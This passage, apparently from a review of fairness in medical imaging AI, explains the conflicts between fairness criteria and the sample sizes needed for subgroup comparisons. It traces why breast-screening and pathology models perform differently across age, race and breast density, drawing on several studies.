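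The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let x be the average score of women with cancer and y the average score of women without it, each the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its cancer rate, so p = px + (1 − p)y. Rearranging gives

p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x)

A model's average score should match the cancer rate in each group. Women with cancer should also average the same score in both groups, and so should healthy women. If the groups' cancer rates differ, a model can meet all these conditions only by predicting perfectly, giving every woman with cancer a score of 100% and every healthy woman 0%. For example, suppose 8 women per 1,000 have cancer in one group and 4 per 1,000 in the other, and women with cancer average a score of 10% in both. To match the cancer rates, healthy women would have to average 0.73% in the first group and 0.36% in the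 second.

Both proofs came out of an argument about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica showed that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to be rated high risk. The score's defenders answered that it was calibrated and had equal PPV. Chouldechova shows that both sides were right about the numbers, which was possible because 51% of the Black defendants in the data had reoffended, compared with 39% of the White defendants.

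The conflict between the three fairness conditions shrinks as the groups' cancer rates converge. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a model can nearly meet all three only if the groups have nearly equal cancer rates or the model predicts almost perfectly. A small difference in cancer rates therefore forces only a small gap in performance, so a large gap in sensitivity between two groups with similar rates needs another explanation.

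Even the best possible model will usually perform differently across groups on some measures. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show that which measures differ depends on how the data arise. Suppose cancers look the same on mammograms in both groups, as do healthy breasts, and only the cancer rate differs. A model that uses only the images will have equal sensitivity and specificity in both groups, but a given score will mean a higher risk in the group with more cancer. If the model also uses each woman's group, it can be calibrated in both, but its sensitivity and specificity will then differ between them.

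The opposite can happen with a questionnaire about age and family history. If women with the same answers have the same risk whatever their group, the best model is calibrated in both groups without knowing a woman's group. Its sensitivity and false positive rate will generally differ between the groups, because high-risk answers are more common in one of them. Real groups rarely fit either case exactly. For instance, if one group has denser breasts, its mammograms look different from the other's.

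### Equal AUCs, unequal errors

Two groups can have the same AUC but different errors at a shared threshold, because AUC depends only on ranking. For example, suppose the scores in group B are those in group A plus 10. The two AUCs are equal, but a shared threshold of 50 can produce different errors in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of women with cancer | 47, 67, 77, 87 | 57, 77, 87, 97 |
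| Scores of women without cancer | 12, 22, 32, 42, 52 | 22, 32, 42, 52, 62 |
| AUC | 19 of 20 pairs = 0.95 | 19 of 20 pairs = 0.95 |
| Sensitivity | 3 of 4 = 75% | 4 of 4 = 100% |
| False positive rate | 1 of 5 = 20% | 2 of 5 = 40% |

A model can have the same AUC in two groups and still make different errors in each. Here the AUC gap is zero, but the model misses a cancer in group A, while in group B it finds every cancer and raises twice as many false alarms as in group A.

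This pattern is common in chest X-ray models. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, built 117 such models from nine publicly available image-analysis networks, gave each model one threshold for all patients, and compared racial groups within each of two hospitals. No model had a statistically significant AUC difference between groups at either hospital. False positive rates differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital, where the median gap was 12 false alarms per 100 healthy X-rays, and in 54 at the other, where it was 6. The group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the lowest sensitivity, like group A in the example.

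Lotfinia and colleagues conclude that developers could examine each group's threshold before retraining a model. The evidence for equal AUCs is weaker than the evidence for unequal false positive rates. At the first hospital, the typical AUC gap was 0.060, but a typical model needed a gap of about 0.082 to reach significance, so smaller real differences in ranking could have gone undetected.

### No worse than human readers

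Developers of mammogram-reading models often require instead that a model perform no worse than human readers in each group. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, the report of the British ARIES study, explains that equal outcomes across groups may be impossible for any reader because age, breast density and ethnicity are linked to how common cancer is and how hard it is to see. A model can still be required not to lower any group's results below the current standard of care.

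The sensitivity of human mammogram reading differs between groups. *Racial Differences in Screening Eligibility by Breast Density After State-Level Insurance Expansion* covers 68,478 screening mammograms at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania. Among White women, screening found 178 cancers and 35 more appeared between screens (interval cancers), which gives a sensitivity of 84%. Among Black women, screening found 215 cancers and 17 more appeared between screens, which gives a sensitivity of 93%. The comparison assumes that the hospital learned of interval cancers equally often in both groups.

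Some of these differences come from the limits of X-ray imaging. In *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, radiologists and a model both had low sensitivity in a group of Korean women. The study suggests that mammography has inherently low sensitivity in small, dense breasts, whether a radiologist or a model reads the images. Rejecting the model for its low sensitivity would have left these women with radiologists whose sensitivity was also low.

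Requiring strictly equal performance can also do harm, because the easiest way to close a gap is often to worsen results for the better-served group. Chakradeo and colleagues treat this as an open ethical question. *The MAMA-MIA Challenge* (Garrucho, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a competition for breast MRI models, combined accuracy with consistency across age, menopausal status and breast density in one score to avoid rewarding equality alone. It found trade-offs between accuracy and consistency. The consistency measure left out tumour subtype because subtype is strongly linked to whether chemotherapy works, which was one of the outcomes the models had to predict.

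The main objection to the human-reader standard is that it can preserve existing gaps. A model at the Pennsylvania hospital could miss 16% of cancers in White women and 7% in Black women indefinitely and still meet the standard. In ARIES, the arrangements that included a model had the same disparities as human double reading.

The standard can even allow a new gap between groups. Suppose human readers find 80% of cancers in each of two groups, and the study accepts any result no more than 5% lower in relative terms, or at least 76%. Given enough data, a model that finds 84% in the first group and 77% in the second passes in both, although it has created a 7-point gap.

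The result also depends on which human reading the model is compared with. At the two London centres, arbitration lowered the readers' sensitivity by almost 8 points, so a model could do better than the final human decision and still do worse than the readers before arbitration. The standard is still useful as a minimum because it shows whether introducing a model would make any group worse off. To find out whether the service has become fairer, researchers also need to compare the gap between groups before and after the model is introduced, which they can usually do with the same data.

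### How many cancers a comparison needs

Estimating a sensitivity of 85% to within 5 points either way takes 196 cancers in each group, by the same formula that gave 246 for a sensitivity of 80%. At 5 cancers per 1,000 women, that means screening about 39,000 women in each group. Screening that many would also be enough to estimate the false positive rate to within about 0.2 points, because nearly all of the women are cancer-free. Studies therefore need far fewer women to detect small gaps in false positive rates than to detect sizeable gaps in sensitivity.

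The gap in sensitivity between two groups is harder to measure precisely than either group's sensitivity, because both estimates are uncertain. With 196 cancers in each group, the margin of error on the gap is 7 points. Reducing it to 5 points takes 392 cancers in each group, or about 78,000 women. A large majority group doesn't help much. If the smaller group has 50 cancers, the margin is about 10 points whether the larger group has 2,000 or 20,000. Roy and colleagues likewise treat the number of positive cases in the smaller group as the effective sample size.

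Counting images as if they were separate patients makes results look more certain than they are, because images of the same woman resemble each other. Lotfinia and colleagues compared the gaps that chance alone would produce under each method. When they sampled whole patients, the typical chance gap was 1.4 times as large for sensitivity and 2.1 times as large for false positive rate as when they counted images. The same problem can arise with mammograms.

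In a small study, finding no significant difference between two groups doesn't show that a model works equally well for both. Suppose a model's true sensitivity is 85% in one group and 75% in the other, so it misses 15% of cancers in the first and 25% in the second. With 50 cancers in each group, a standard test at the 5% level would detect this difference only about a quarter of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 250 cancers per group.

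To support a claim of equality, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference they would tolerate and then rule out anything larger. In a non-inferiority test, this limit is called the margin. With a 5-point margin, a model passes when the whole confidence interval for its difference from the comparator lies above −5 points. A model can therefore fail even when its measured performance is better than the comparator's. Among the most deprived tenth of women, Kelly and colleagues' system had a sensitivity 7 points higher than the first reader's, but it failed the 5-point margin because the interval extended down to −10.3 points.

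Such a test needs about 800 cancers in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that two equally well-served groups differ by less than 5 percentage points in sensitivity. Comparing a model with a human reader on the same women takes fewer cancers, because the two agree on most cases. If they disagree on 15% of cancers, about 470 are enough. This is one practical reason the human-reader standard is popular.

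The size of the margin matters as much as the number of cancers. A 5-point margin on sensitivity allows one extra missed cancer per 20 women with cancer, while the same margin on specificity could allow false alarms to almost double.

### Many groups and many tests

Measured gaps between the best and worst groups appear even when a model works equally well for everyone. If five groups each have 50 cancers and the true sensitivity is 85% in all of them, the highest and lowest measured values will differ by about 12 percentage points on average. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore compare each observed gap with the gap they would expect by chance. For AUC at the first hospital, the typical observed gap was 0.060 and the typical gap expected by chance was 0.046.

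Testing many groups makes false findings more likely. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so here each p-value must be below 0.25%. Sutariya and Petersen use the Holm–Bonferroni version, which applies that threshold to the strongest result and progressively looser ones to the rest. Lotfinia and colleagues instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported differences that are false.

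All these corrections make real gaps harder to find, which is a serious drawback in a safety check. Non-inferiority tests have the opposite problem, because a model that is as good as the human readers in every group can still fail. If it must pass in each of ten groups and has a 90% chance in each, it will pass all ten only about 35% of the time.

Women belong to several groups at once, and a model may fail only where those groups overlap, for example among older Black women with dense breasts. Five ethnic groups, four age bands and four density grades make 80 combinations. If each combination requires 39,000 women, a study would need more than 3 million, and even more because the combinations aren't equally common.

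Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox lets researchers set a minimum group size and limit how many features it combines to define a group. It compares each group with people who share none of its defining features. For example, it would compare Black women with dense breasts to non-Black women without dense breasts, so a performance gap could come from either feature alone. Sutariya and Petersen also warn against choosing which groups to test after seeing the results.

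An algorithm can also search for the affected groups. Neher and Wolfson's "unfairness tree" ranks patients by one feature at a time, such as age, and plots the cumulative shares of observed cases and predicted risk along that ranking. If women under 50 have 30% of the cancers but only 20% of the predicted risk, the two curves are 10 percentage points apart at age 50. The test statistic is the largest distance between the curves, and the algorithm shuffles the data randomly 500 times to estimate how large that distance would be by chance. After correcting for the number of features tested, it splits the patients on the feature with the strongest evidence of a difference and repeats the process within each group.

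Neher and Wolfson tried the method on simulated data and on six models that predict death after a heart attack. Age, sex and blood pressure were among the features linked to differences. They recommend checking the resulting groups on separate data, because small groups can be unstable. The test compares shares, so it would not detect a model that halves everyone's predicted risk. Researchers also need to check overall calibration.

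Algorithms can also search images for groups with unequal performance without using patient records. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested a model for detecting enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. They grouped 22,281 test images into 15 clusters by their visual features and the model's predictions. Sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% across the clusters, but only from 39% to 60% across groups based on recorded information such as age, race and type of X-ray view.

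Part of that wide range follows from the method. A cluster made up mostly of images that the model classifies as positive will, almost by definition, have high sensitivity and low specificity, and the cluster with 98% sensitivity had a specificity of 2%. The method explains other differences less easily. Two clusters with similar recorded characteristics, both linked to devices such as tubes and lines, differed by 24 percentage points in sensitivity, and the reason was not clear from the available information. An expert would have to look at the images to find out what the patients in each cluster had in common.

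## Why performance differs between groups

A model can make more errors in one group of women than in another for at least five reasons. The training data may include too few women from the group. These women may differ from others in age, breast density or type of tumour. The records of who had cancer may be less accurate for them. Their hospitals may use different machines or prepare tissue differently. The model may also rely on a shortcut, which is a feature that was correlated with cancer in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease.

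Performance gaps often have several causes at once. If one hospital in a dataset treats most of the Black women, stains its tissue slides darker than the others and receives more advanced tumours, a gap in model performance between Black and White women could come from any of these factors. The most useful evidence therefore comes from experiments that change one factor at a time.

### Too few examples

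Training adjusts a model to make its average error as small as possible. With two groups of women, the average is

average error = share₁ × error₁ + share₂ × error₂

Suppose group 1 supplies 95% of the training examples and group 2 supplies 5%. An adjustment that cuts group 1's error by 1 point and raises group 2's by 15 points lowers the average error by 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.2 points, so training to minimize average error keeps it. This conflict between the groups arises only if cancers, or healthy breasts, look different in each, because otherwise a model can learn from the larger group what applies to the smaller one.

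*Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) tested whether using equal numbers of patients from each age group removes a performance gap between the groups. The study used MAMA-MIA, a public collection of MRI scans from 1,506 women with breast cancer. The model outlined the tumour, and the researchers used the Dice score to compare its outline with one drawn by expert radiologists. The score is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two volumes, so a perfect match scores 1.

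Only 349 of the women were 40 or younger, so the researchers cut the other two age groups to 349 each and trained the model on these 1,047 cases. It scored 0.730 for the youngest women, 0.733 for those aged about 40 to 55 and 0.770 for those over 55. The gap of 0.040 between the youngest and the oldest was statistically significant (p = 0.026). Since the youngest and middle groups scored almost the same, the gap looks more like an advantage for women over 55 than a problem specific to the youngest.

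It is unclear whether balancing shrank the gap at all. In *Who Does Your Algorithm Fail?*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) found a larger age gap, 0.053, in the automatically drawn outlines that come with MAMA-MIA. But the program that drew them was trained on a different dataset, and neither paper reports a model trained on MAMA-MIA's original mix of ages.

The researchers then gave each age group the same number of easy cases (143) and hard cases (206), classed by how well the automatic outline matched the expert one and by two experts' ratings. The gap was still 0.036. Parikh and colleagues conclude that the hard cases of younger women differ in kind. The experiment fits that conclusion, but two categories are a coarse measure, and the "hard" cases in younger women may simply be harder than those in older women.

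Tumour size can't easily explain the gap. Tumours in the youngest group were 66% larger by volume on average, which should have raised the group's scores. An outline drawn 1 mm too wide around a ball 20 mm across scores 0.86, while the same error around a ball with 66% more volume scores 0.88. Simple measures of shape did not differ significantly between the age groups. Other possible explanations include denser surrounding tissue and tumours that spread through the breast without forming a clear mass.

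In *An Investigation into Race Bias in Random Forest Models*, Huti, Lee and colleagues (2023) instead varied the racial mix of the training data. They took 529 numerical measurements of the breast and tumour from MRI scans of 854 women (651 White and 203 Black) at Duke Hospital in North Carolina. They trained random forests to recognise luminal A tumours, a common hormone-sensitive type. One training set had 325 White and 101 Black women, one had only the White women and one had only the Black women. The table gives averages across four selections of measurements.

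| Training set | Accuracy, White women | Accuracy, Black women |
|---|---|---|
| 325 White and 101 Black women | 66.5% | 60.3% |
| 325 White women | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| 101 Black women | 57.3% | 60.8% |

The models did better on women of the race they were trained on, as expected if a shortage of examples explains the gap. For Black women, training on 101 Black women worked as well as training on all 426 women, so adding the 325 White women had no measurable benefit. However, the test group had only 102 Black women, so the difference between 57.0% and 60.8% amounts to about four women.

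Accuracy is also a poor measure here because the mix of tumour types differs between the groups. In the whole dataset, 68% of the White women and 53% of the Black women had luminal A tumours. A rule that classified every tumour as luminal A would therefore be 15 percentage points more accurate for White women, without using the scan. Huti and colleagues say the cause of the gap has not yet been established. An earlier study of the same scans, which kept the hospital's own racial mix and compared White women with all others, found no significant difference in performance.

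*Evaluating algorithmic bias on biomarker classification of breast cancer pathology reports* (2025) found a gap in performance between places but not between races, using a much larger dataset of 594,875 written reports on 178,121 tumours from six American cancer registries. The models extracted the results of three standard tests from the text, such as whether the tumour responds to oestrogen. Accuracy was highest for Seattle, the registry that had supplied the most reports. In every other registry, the balanced error rate, which averages the error rates for positive and negative results, was more than 1.25 times Seattle's.

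No ratio for race, Hispanic ethnicity, age or socioeconomic status reached 1.25. That makes sense if the difficulty lies in how laboratories write their reports, since a laboratory probably uses the same wording for all its patients. Seattle did best, but the comparison can't show that this was because it supplied the most data, since Seattle's reports may have been easier to process.

Having fewer patients from a group in the training data does not seem to fully explain why models perform worse for that group. Researchers at the hospital group Mass General Brigham trained models to classify breast cancers from tissue slides, using public collections made up mostly of White patients. According to Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models*, the models were 3.7 points less accurate for Black patients than for White patients, and giving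 under-represented groups more weight in training reduced such gaps only marginally. A later Harvard study tested four slide models on 20 types of cancer and found unequal performance in about 29% of the tasks, including worse classification of breast cancers in younger patients. Caruso, in *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples*, reports that some gaps persisted even where the groups were of comparable size.

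### Biology and case mix

Case mix, the proportions of different kinds of patient in a group, varies a great deal between mammogram collections. Germani, Selin-Türk and colleagues (2025) assembled ten collections for *Bias and Generalizability of Foundation Models across Datasets in Breast Mammography*. The women averaged 44 years old in the Vietnamese collection and 59 in one from the United States and Australia. In the samples the researchers selected, 91% of the Vietnamese images with a density grade showed dense breasts (grades C and D), compared with 31% of the Portuguese ones.

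Tumours also differ between groups. Among Huti and colleagues' patients, 39% of the Black women and 22% of the White women had tumours without oestrogen receptors, which doctors treat differently and which can look different on a scan. Referral adds to these differences, and according to the review *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*, training data for slide models often come from large academic centres.

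How common cancer is changes the meaning of a risk score as well as the PPV, even when each tumour looks the same everywhere. A calibrated score combines two things: the evidence in the image and the share of women in the training data who had cancer. In terms of odds,

odds of cancer = strength of the evidence × odds of cancer before the test

In a dataset where half the lumps are malignant, much like the one from Dhaka, the odds of malignancy before the test are 1. A score of 80% means odds of 4, so the evidence from the image multiplies the odds by 4. In a clinic where one lump in ten is malignant, the odds before the test are 1/9, and the same evidence raises them to 4/9, a risk of 31%. The model would still show 80%. If one ethnic group comes mostly from clinics where half the lumps are malignant and another from clinics where one in ten is, the model will overestimate risk in the second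 group, even though it processes every image the same way.

Breast density can similarly produce a gap in false alarms between groups. In an invented example, a model wrongly flags 5% of healthy women with non-dense breasts and 10% of those with dense breasts, regardless of group.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy women with dense breasts | 40% | 70% |
| False positive rate, non-dense | 5% | 5% |
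| False positive rate, dense | 10% | 10% |
| Overall false positive rate | 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 10% = 7% | 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 10% = 8.5% |
| Rate if 55% of each group had dense breasts | 7.75% | 7.75% |

The last row is an example of standardisation. Researchers calculate each group's rate within each level of density, then average those rates using the same mix of densities for both groups. The 1.5-point gap disappears because it came entirely from the difference in density between the groups.

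Part of a gap usually remains after standardising for breast density. If the model's false positive rates in group 2 were 7% for non-dense and 12% for dense breasts, the overall rate would be 10.5%, 3.5 points above group 1's. With both groups standardised to 55% dense breasts, the rates would be 7.75% in group 1 and 9.75% in group 2. Density would account for 1.5 points of the gap, and the other 2 points would need another explanation.

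Standardisation can also reveal a gap that does not appear in the overall figures. In an invented example of two groups of women with cancer, 70% of tumours are small in group 1, but only 40% are in group 2, where women see a doctor later. The model finds 60% of small tumours and 95% of large ones in group 1, but 50% and 90% in group 2. Its overall sensitivity is 70.5% in group 1 and 74% in group 2. Overall sensitivity is higher in group 2, even though the model does worse there on both sizes of tumour, because late diagnosis means more of that group's tumours are large and easier to detect.

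Adjusting for breast density shows whether a model makes errors at the same rate in women from different groups whose breasts are equally dense. The adjustment doesn't change how many women those errors affect. In the table, 85 of every 1,000 healthy women in group 2 still get a false alarm, compared with 70 in group 1.

The adjustment is a useful explanation when it helps a hospital decide what to fix. If density accounts for the whole gap, a separate threshold for each ethnic group would be the wrong remedy, because women in group 1 with dense breasts would still have the same problem. If human readers also raise twice as many false alarms in dense breasts, the limit may lie in the X-ray, and a different kind of scan may help more than a different model.

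Adjusting for breast density becomes an excuse when the developers could have reduced the errors in dense breasts and didn't, for instance because few women in their training data had them. The false positive rate of 10% is then a property of the model, and it harms group 2 most. Adjustment can also hide the effects of unequal care. If clinics in poor areas have older machines, and a model makes more errors on images from those machines, a comparison of women scanned on the same machine would show no gap between rich and poor, although poor women would still get more wrong results. Stage at diagnosis raises the same difficulty when it reflects how long a woman waited to see a doctor. Researchers can avoid both mistakes by publishing the unadjusted and adjusted figures side by side, with the reason for each adjustment.

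### Wrong or missing labels

A label is the recorded answer that a model is trained to reproduce, such as "cancer" or "no cancer". If the labels are less accurate for one group, the model learns the errors, and a test that uses the same kind of label may not detect them.

Datasets often use radiologists' opinions instead of biopsies to label cancers, as the Vietnamese collection does. Suppose two groups each have 100 women with cancer, and radiologists recognise 90 of the cancers in the first group and 70 in the second, where breasts are denser. A model that copied the radiologists exactly would have 100% sensitivity in both groups when judged against their opinions, but its true sensitivity would be 90% in the first group and 70% in the second.

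Parikh and colleagues measured the effect of poor labels directly in the MRI experiments, because every MAMA-MIA scan has both an expert outline and an automatic one. They trained models on one type of outline and tested them against either the same type or the other, each time with 349 women per age group.

| Outlines used for training | Outlines used for testing | Youngest | Middle | Oldest | Gap, oldest minus youngest |
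|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | 0.730 | 0.733 | 0.770 | 0.040 |
| Expert | Automatic | 0.694 | 0.710 | 0.750 | 0.056 |
| Automatic | Expert | 0.680 | 0.713 | 0.746 | 0.066 |

The first two rows describe the same model, but its age gap looks 40% larger than it is when judged against the automatic outlines. Parikh and colleagues call this the "biased ruler" effect. Poor labels like these can also hide a gap if the model makes the same mistakes as the labels, as the example of the radiologists shows.

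In the third row, the model was trained on the automatic outlines, and its true gap grew by 66%. The poor labels lowered the score by 0.051 for the youngest women, about twice the drop of 0.025 for the oldest. This matters in practice because developers often save experts' time by training models on outlines drawn by another program.

Another experiment by Parikh and colleagues is weaker evidence than they suggest. They replaced the best expert outlines of one age group with automatic ones, saw gaps of 0.042 and 0.057, and concluded that the change had no meaningful effect. But they replaced only outlines where the automatic version already agreed closely with the expert's, so little could have changed. The 0.057 gap is also 43% larger than the original 0.040, about the same increase that they treat as important in the "biased ruler" comparison. They report no statistical test of whether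 the gaps differ.

Missing records of interval cancers inflate measured sensitivity and corrupt the training labels. Suppose a model flags 70 of 100 cancers at screening, and the cancer registry misses half of the 30 that appear later. The measured sensitivity is then 70/85, or 82%, instead of 70%. In training, the mammograms of the 15 missing cancers are labeled "healthy". If the group with more women lost to follow-up also has cancers that are harder to see, the model learns to classify those images as normal.

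Unequal access to screening affects which cancers get into the data. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Ethnic Gaps in Breast Cancer Screening Diagnoses in England* describes a study of 86,564 adults in England diagnosed with breast cancer between 2009 and 2018. The adjusted odds that the cancer had been found through screening were 0.87 times as high for Asian patients as for White patients, 0.71 times as high for Black patients and 0.67 times as high for patients of mixed ethnicity. If screening found a third of the cancers in White patients, odds 0.71 times as high would mean it found about 26% in Black patients. The study did not establish why the odds differed.

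In a training set of English screening mammograms, Black women would therefore account for a smaller share of cancers than they do of all breast cancers. The missing cases are also unlikely to be a random sample. Black patients had 39% higher adjusted odds than White patients of being diagnosed after an emergency hospital visit, which often means the disease is advanced.

Experts also disagree when they assess tissue. In *Machine learning-based assessment of tumor-infiltrating lymphocytes in breast cancer histopathology*, Dunenova, Sarsembayev and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies of models that assess immune cells in breast tumours and described pathologists' scoring of these cells as subjective and variable. Such disagreement limits how accurate any model can appear, but it creates a performance gap between groups only if pathologists disagree more about one group's slides or err more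 often in one direction when scoring them.

### Machines, film and stain

Tissue slides vary even more than mammograms from different machines. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) lists the sources of variation. Laboratories freeze tissue or preserve it in formalin, which leaves different marks. They also use different recipes and timings for the purple and pink stains. Slide scanners differ in calibration, magnification and image compression.

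Germani and colleagues' results suggest how much such differences can matter. They used a model that turns an image into a list of numbers, and trained a separate classifier on each mammogram collection. The classifiers' average F1 score for diagnosis was 0.73 on new images from the same collection and 0.32 on the other collections. In a plot of the numbers, images from the same collection formed tight clusters, so it was easy to tell which collection an image came from.

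The machines are probably only part of the reason. The collections also differ in their labels, breast density and patient age. The Iraqi collection has no benign cases, so a classifier trained on it could not learn to recognise them and would score lower on any collection that has them.

Differences in equipment create a performance gap between groups of women only if the groups are scanned on different machines. At Duke Hospital, GE machines scanned 69% of the White women and 66% of the Black women, and Siemens machines scanned the rest. The make of scanner therefore probably doesn't explain the racial gap that Huti and colleagues measured. It would be a leading possible explanation in a dataset where most Black women come from one hospital.

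Training on several kinds of image can remove the problem. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* describes a model that grades breast density, trained on both standard digital mammograms and "synthetic" ones, which a computer assembles from a three-dimensional scan. It worked well on both types, and for both Black and White women, without further adjustment. All the images came from one manufacturer's machines, so the study didn't test differences between manufacturers.

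Correcting the colour of slides is less effective than it looks to the eye. Howard and colleagues took 69 breast cancer slides from a single hospital, to keep preparation as uniform as possible, and added an artificial staining flaw to 23 of them. A model could identify those 23 perfectly (AUC 1.00). After the researchers applied standard methods for evening out the stain, including converting the images to grey, the AUC was still at least 0.93.

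Developers of slide models address differences in stains and scanners more often than differences between groups of patients. Dunenova and colleagues sorted the 51 studies they reviewed into three types by purpose. Depending on the type, 63% to 83% of studies dealt with differences in scanners or stains, but only 28% to 57% compared results between groups of patients or assessed fairness.

### Shortcuts

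Suppose two hospitals each supply 100 slides. The first uses a dark stain and specialises in difficult cases, and 60 of its tumours are aggressive. The second uses a pale stain, and 20 of its tumours are aggressive. A model that used only the darkness of the stain would have an AUC of 0.71 on the combined slides, but 0.5 within either hospital. If most of the Black women went to the first hospital and most of the White women to the second, the model would, on average, rate Black women's tumours as more aggressive than those of White women with identical disease.

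Howard and colleagues found that a model can identify which hospital supplied a slide. They used The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public American collection of tumour samples from many hospitals that developers have used to train many slide models. For six types of cancer, the model's average AUC was between 0.96 and 0.998, and the averages stayed above 0.85 after the slides were colour-corrected. A model given only the patients' clinical details averaged 0.62. *Biased data, biased AI* (Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues, 2023) also reports that neural networks can predict where the collection's images came from.

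The researchers then checked whether models that predict medical features depend on the hospital. They trained and tested each model twice, once with slides from the same hospital allowed in both the training and test sets, and once with each hospital's slides kept in a single set. Of the 56 features that models could predict in the first setup, 51 were harder to predict in the second, and 20 were no longer predictable.

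For breast cancer, the largest effects were on predictions about the patient more than the tumour. The AUC for predicting genetic ancestry fell from 0.798 to 0.507, about the level of chance. Predictions of hormone receptor status, and of whether a tumour was ductal or lobular (the two main microscopic types), barely changed. These features have a visible basis in the tissue, so recognising the hospital helps a model less.

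The University of Chicago is an example of how a shortcut can cause errors for particular patients. It was the only site where most of the breast cancer slides came from patients of African ancestry. Models trained in the ordinary way wrongly assigned African ancestry to European patients there more often than models trained without Chicago slides. This part of the study had only 20 patients, 3 of them European. Howard and colleagues point out that keeping hospitals apart can also be too strict, because it can erase a real biological pattern that occurs at only one site.

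Mammograms also contain information about race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained a model on images from 27,160 women at Emory University, about half of them Black and half White. It distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.81 when it used all of a woman's images. Breast density alone gave 0.54, and density combined with age gave 0.61, so these two factors explain little of the model's performance. The model did about as well when the researchers limited the images to one type of machine or one hospital location, which makes it less likely that it relied on differences in equipment.

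Gichoya and colleagues could not identify which image feature revealed race. They ran more experiments on chest X-rays, where models still recognised race in images filtered so heavily that radiologists could not identify them as X-rays. The evidence for mammograms is thinner, and although the paper's summary lists the mammogram result under external validation, the training and test images both came from Emory. The researchers also state that they did not establish any new disparity in how well models detect disease.

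In *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026) found that race is visible on breast slides through more than the hospital's stain, although Howard and colleagues' results might suggest otherwise. Their dataset was much larger than Howard's, with 1.3 million slides from 257,322 patients across 25 organs, and came from New York's Mount Sinai health system, which stains and scans its slides centrally. From breast slides, a model recognised a woman's age group with an average AUC of 0.882 and her self-reported race with an average AUC of 0.750.

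Differences in diagnosis could have produced these figures, since young women have more fibroadenomas (benign lumps) and older women more invasive cancers. Chen and colleagues therefore grouped the cases by the wording of the diagnosis and measured the AUC within each diagnostic group. The AUC fell only slightly, to 0.874 for age and 0.743 for race. Giving each age or racial group equal weight in training also made little difference across the 25 organs.

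The differences by age have a plausible biological explanation, because the milk-producing lobules shrink as women get older. The cause of the differences by race is still unclear. Chen and colleagues' model may have used real differences in tissue, or differences in which women had biopsies and why, which the wording of a diagnosis doesn't fully capture. Its training and test slides also came from the same health system. The two studies also measured different things. Howard and colleagues used genetic ancestry, and they had only 905 breast cases.

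As Chen and colleagues stress, a model that can recognise race doesn't necessarily use it to detect cancer. The studies that come closest to testing whether models do this mostly concern other parts of the body. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* used models already trained to detect disease in chest X-rays, eye images and skin photographs. The researchers froze the part of each model that extracts features from the image, then trained a new final layer to predict age, sex or race from those features. This worked across diseases and types of image, so the models had picked up demographic information while learning only to recognise disease. The study links stronger encoding of this information to larger gaps between groups. *Drop the shortcuts*, a study of chest X-rays and brain MRI scans, also concludes that models can exploit demographic features, which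 can lead to unequal performance.

The Harvard study of four slide models proposes a mechanism for breast tissue. Models can pick up signs of a mutation that is common in one type of cancer and use them to identify that type. In a group of patients where the mutation is rarer, these signs are missing more often, so the models make more mistakes. This can happen even though the signs, unlike stain colour, have a real connection to the disease.

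Models that read text may depend less on race. *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* examined a model that uses pathology reports to identify where in the body a cancer began. Few of the features it used also helped predict race. Removing these features changed the model's F1 scores for White, Black and Asian patients by at most 1.1 percentage points. Scores for smaller racial groups changed more, but those groups had too few patients to measure the effect precisely.

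## Results by ethnicity, age and breast density in mammogram reading

Researchers test whether a model makes more errors for some groups of women than for others by running the trained model on mammograms from a single screening population. Within one population, the screening interval, the human readers and usually the machines are similar for everyone, so a difference between groups has fewer possible explanations. Results are fairly consistent for age and breast density but not for ethnicity, partly because some studies compare groups of women with each other while others compare the model with human readers.

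### False alarms at two American hospitals

Nguyen, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Patient Characteristics Impact Performance of AI Algorithm*, ran a commercial system on mammograms from 4,855 women at Duke University Medical Center in North Carolina. The images came from digital breast tomosynthesis (DBT), which builds a three-dimensional picture of the breast from several X-rays. None of the women had a breast cancer diagnosis in the next two years, so every flag was a false positive. The sample had 1,316 White, 1,261 Black, 1,351 Asian and 927 Hispanic women, according to *Age, Race Impact AI Performance on Digital Mammograms* (2024), a press release from the journal's publisher, RSNA. The trade publication DOTmed identifies the system as iCAD's ProFound AI 3.0.

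Imaging Technology News (2024) reported that the odds of a false alarm were 1.5 times as high for Black women as for White women, and 0.7 times as high for Asian women. Odds are the chance of a flag divided by the chance of no flag. If the system flagged 10% of healthy White women, it would flag about 14% of healthy Black women and 7% of healthy Asian women. Women aged 71 to 80 had more false alarms than women aged 51 to 60, and women aged 41 to 50 had fewer. The system gave a 59-year-old Black woman a score of 96 because of calcium deposits in her blood vessels, which are not a sign of breast cancer.

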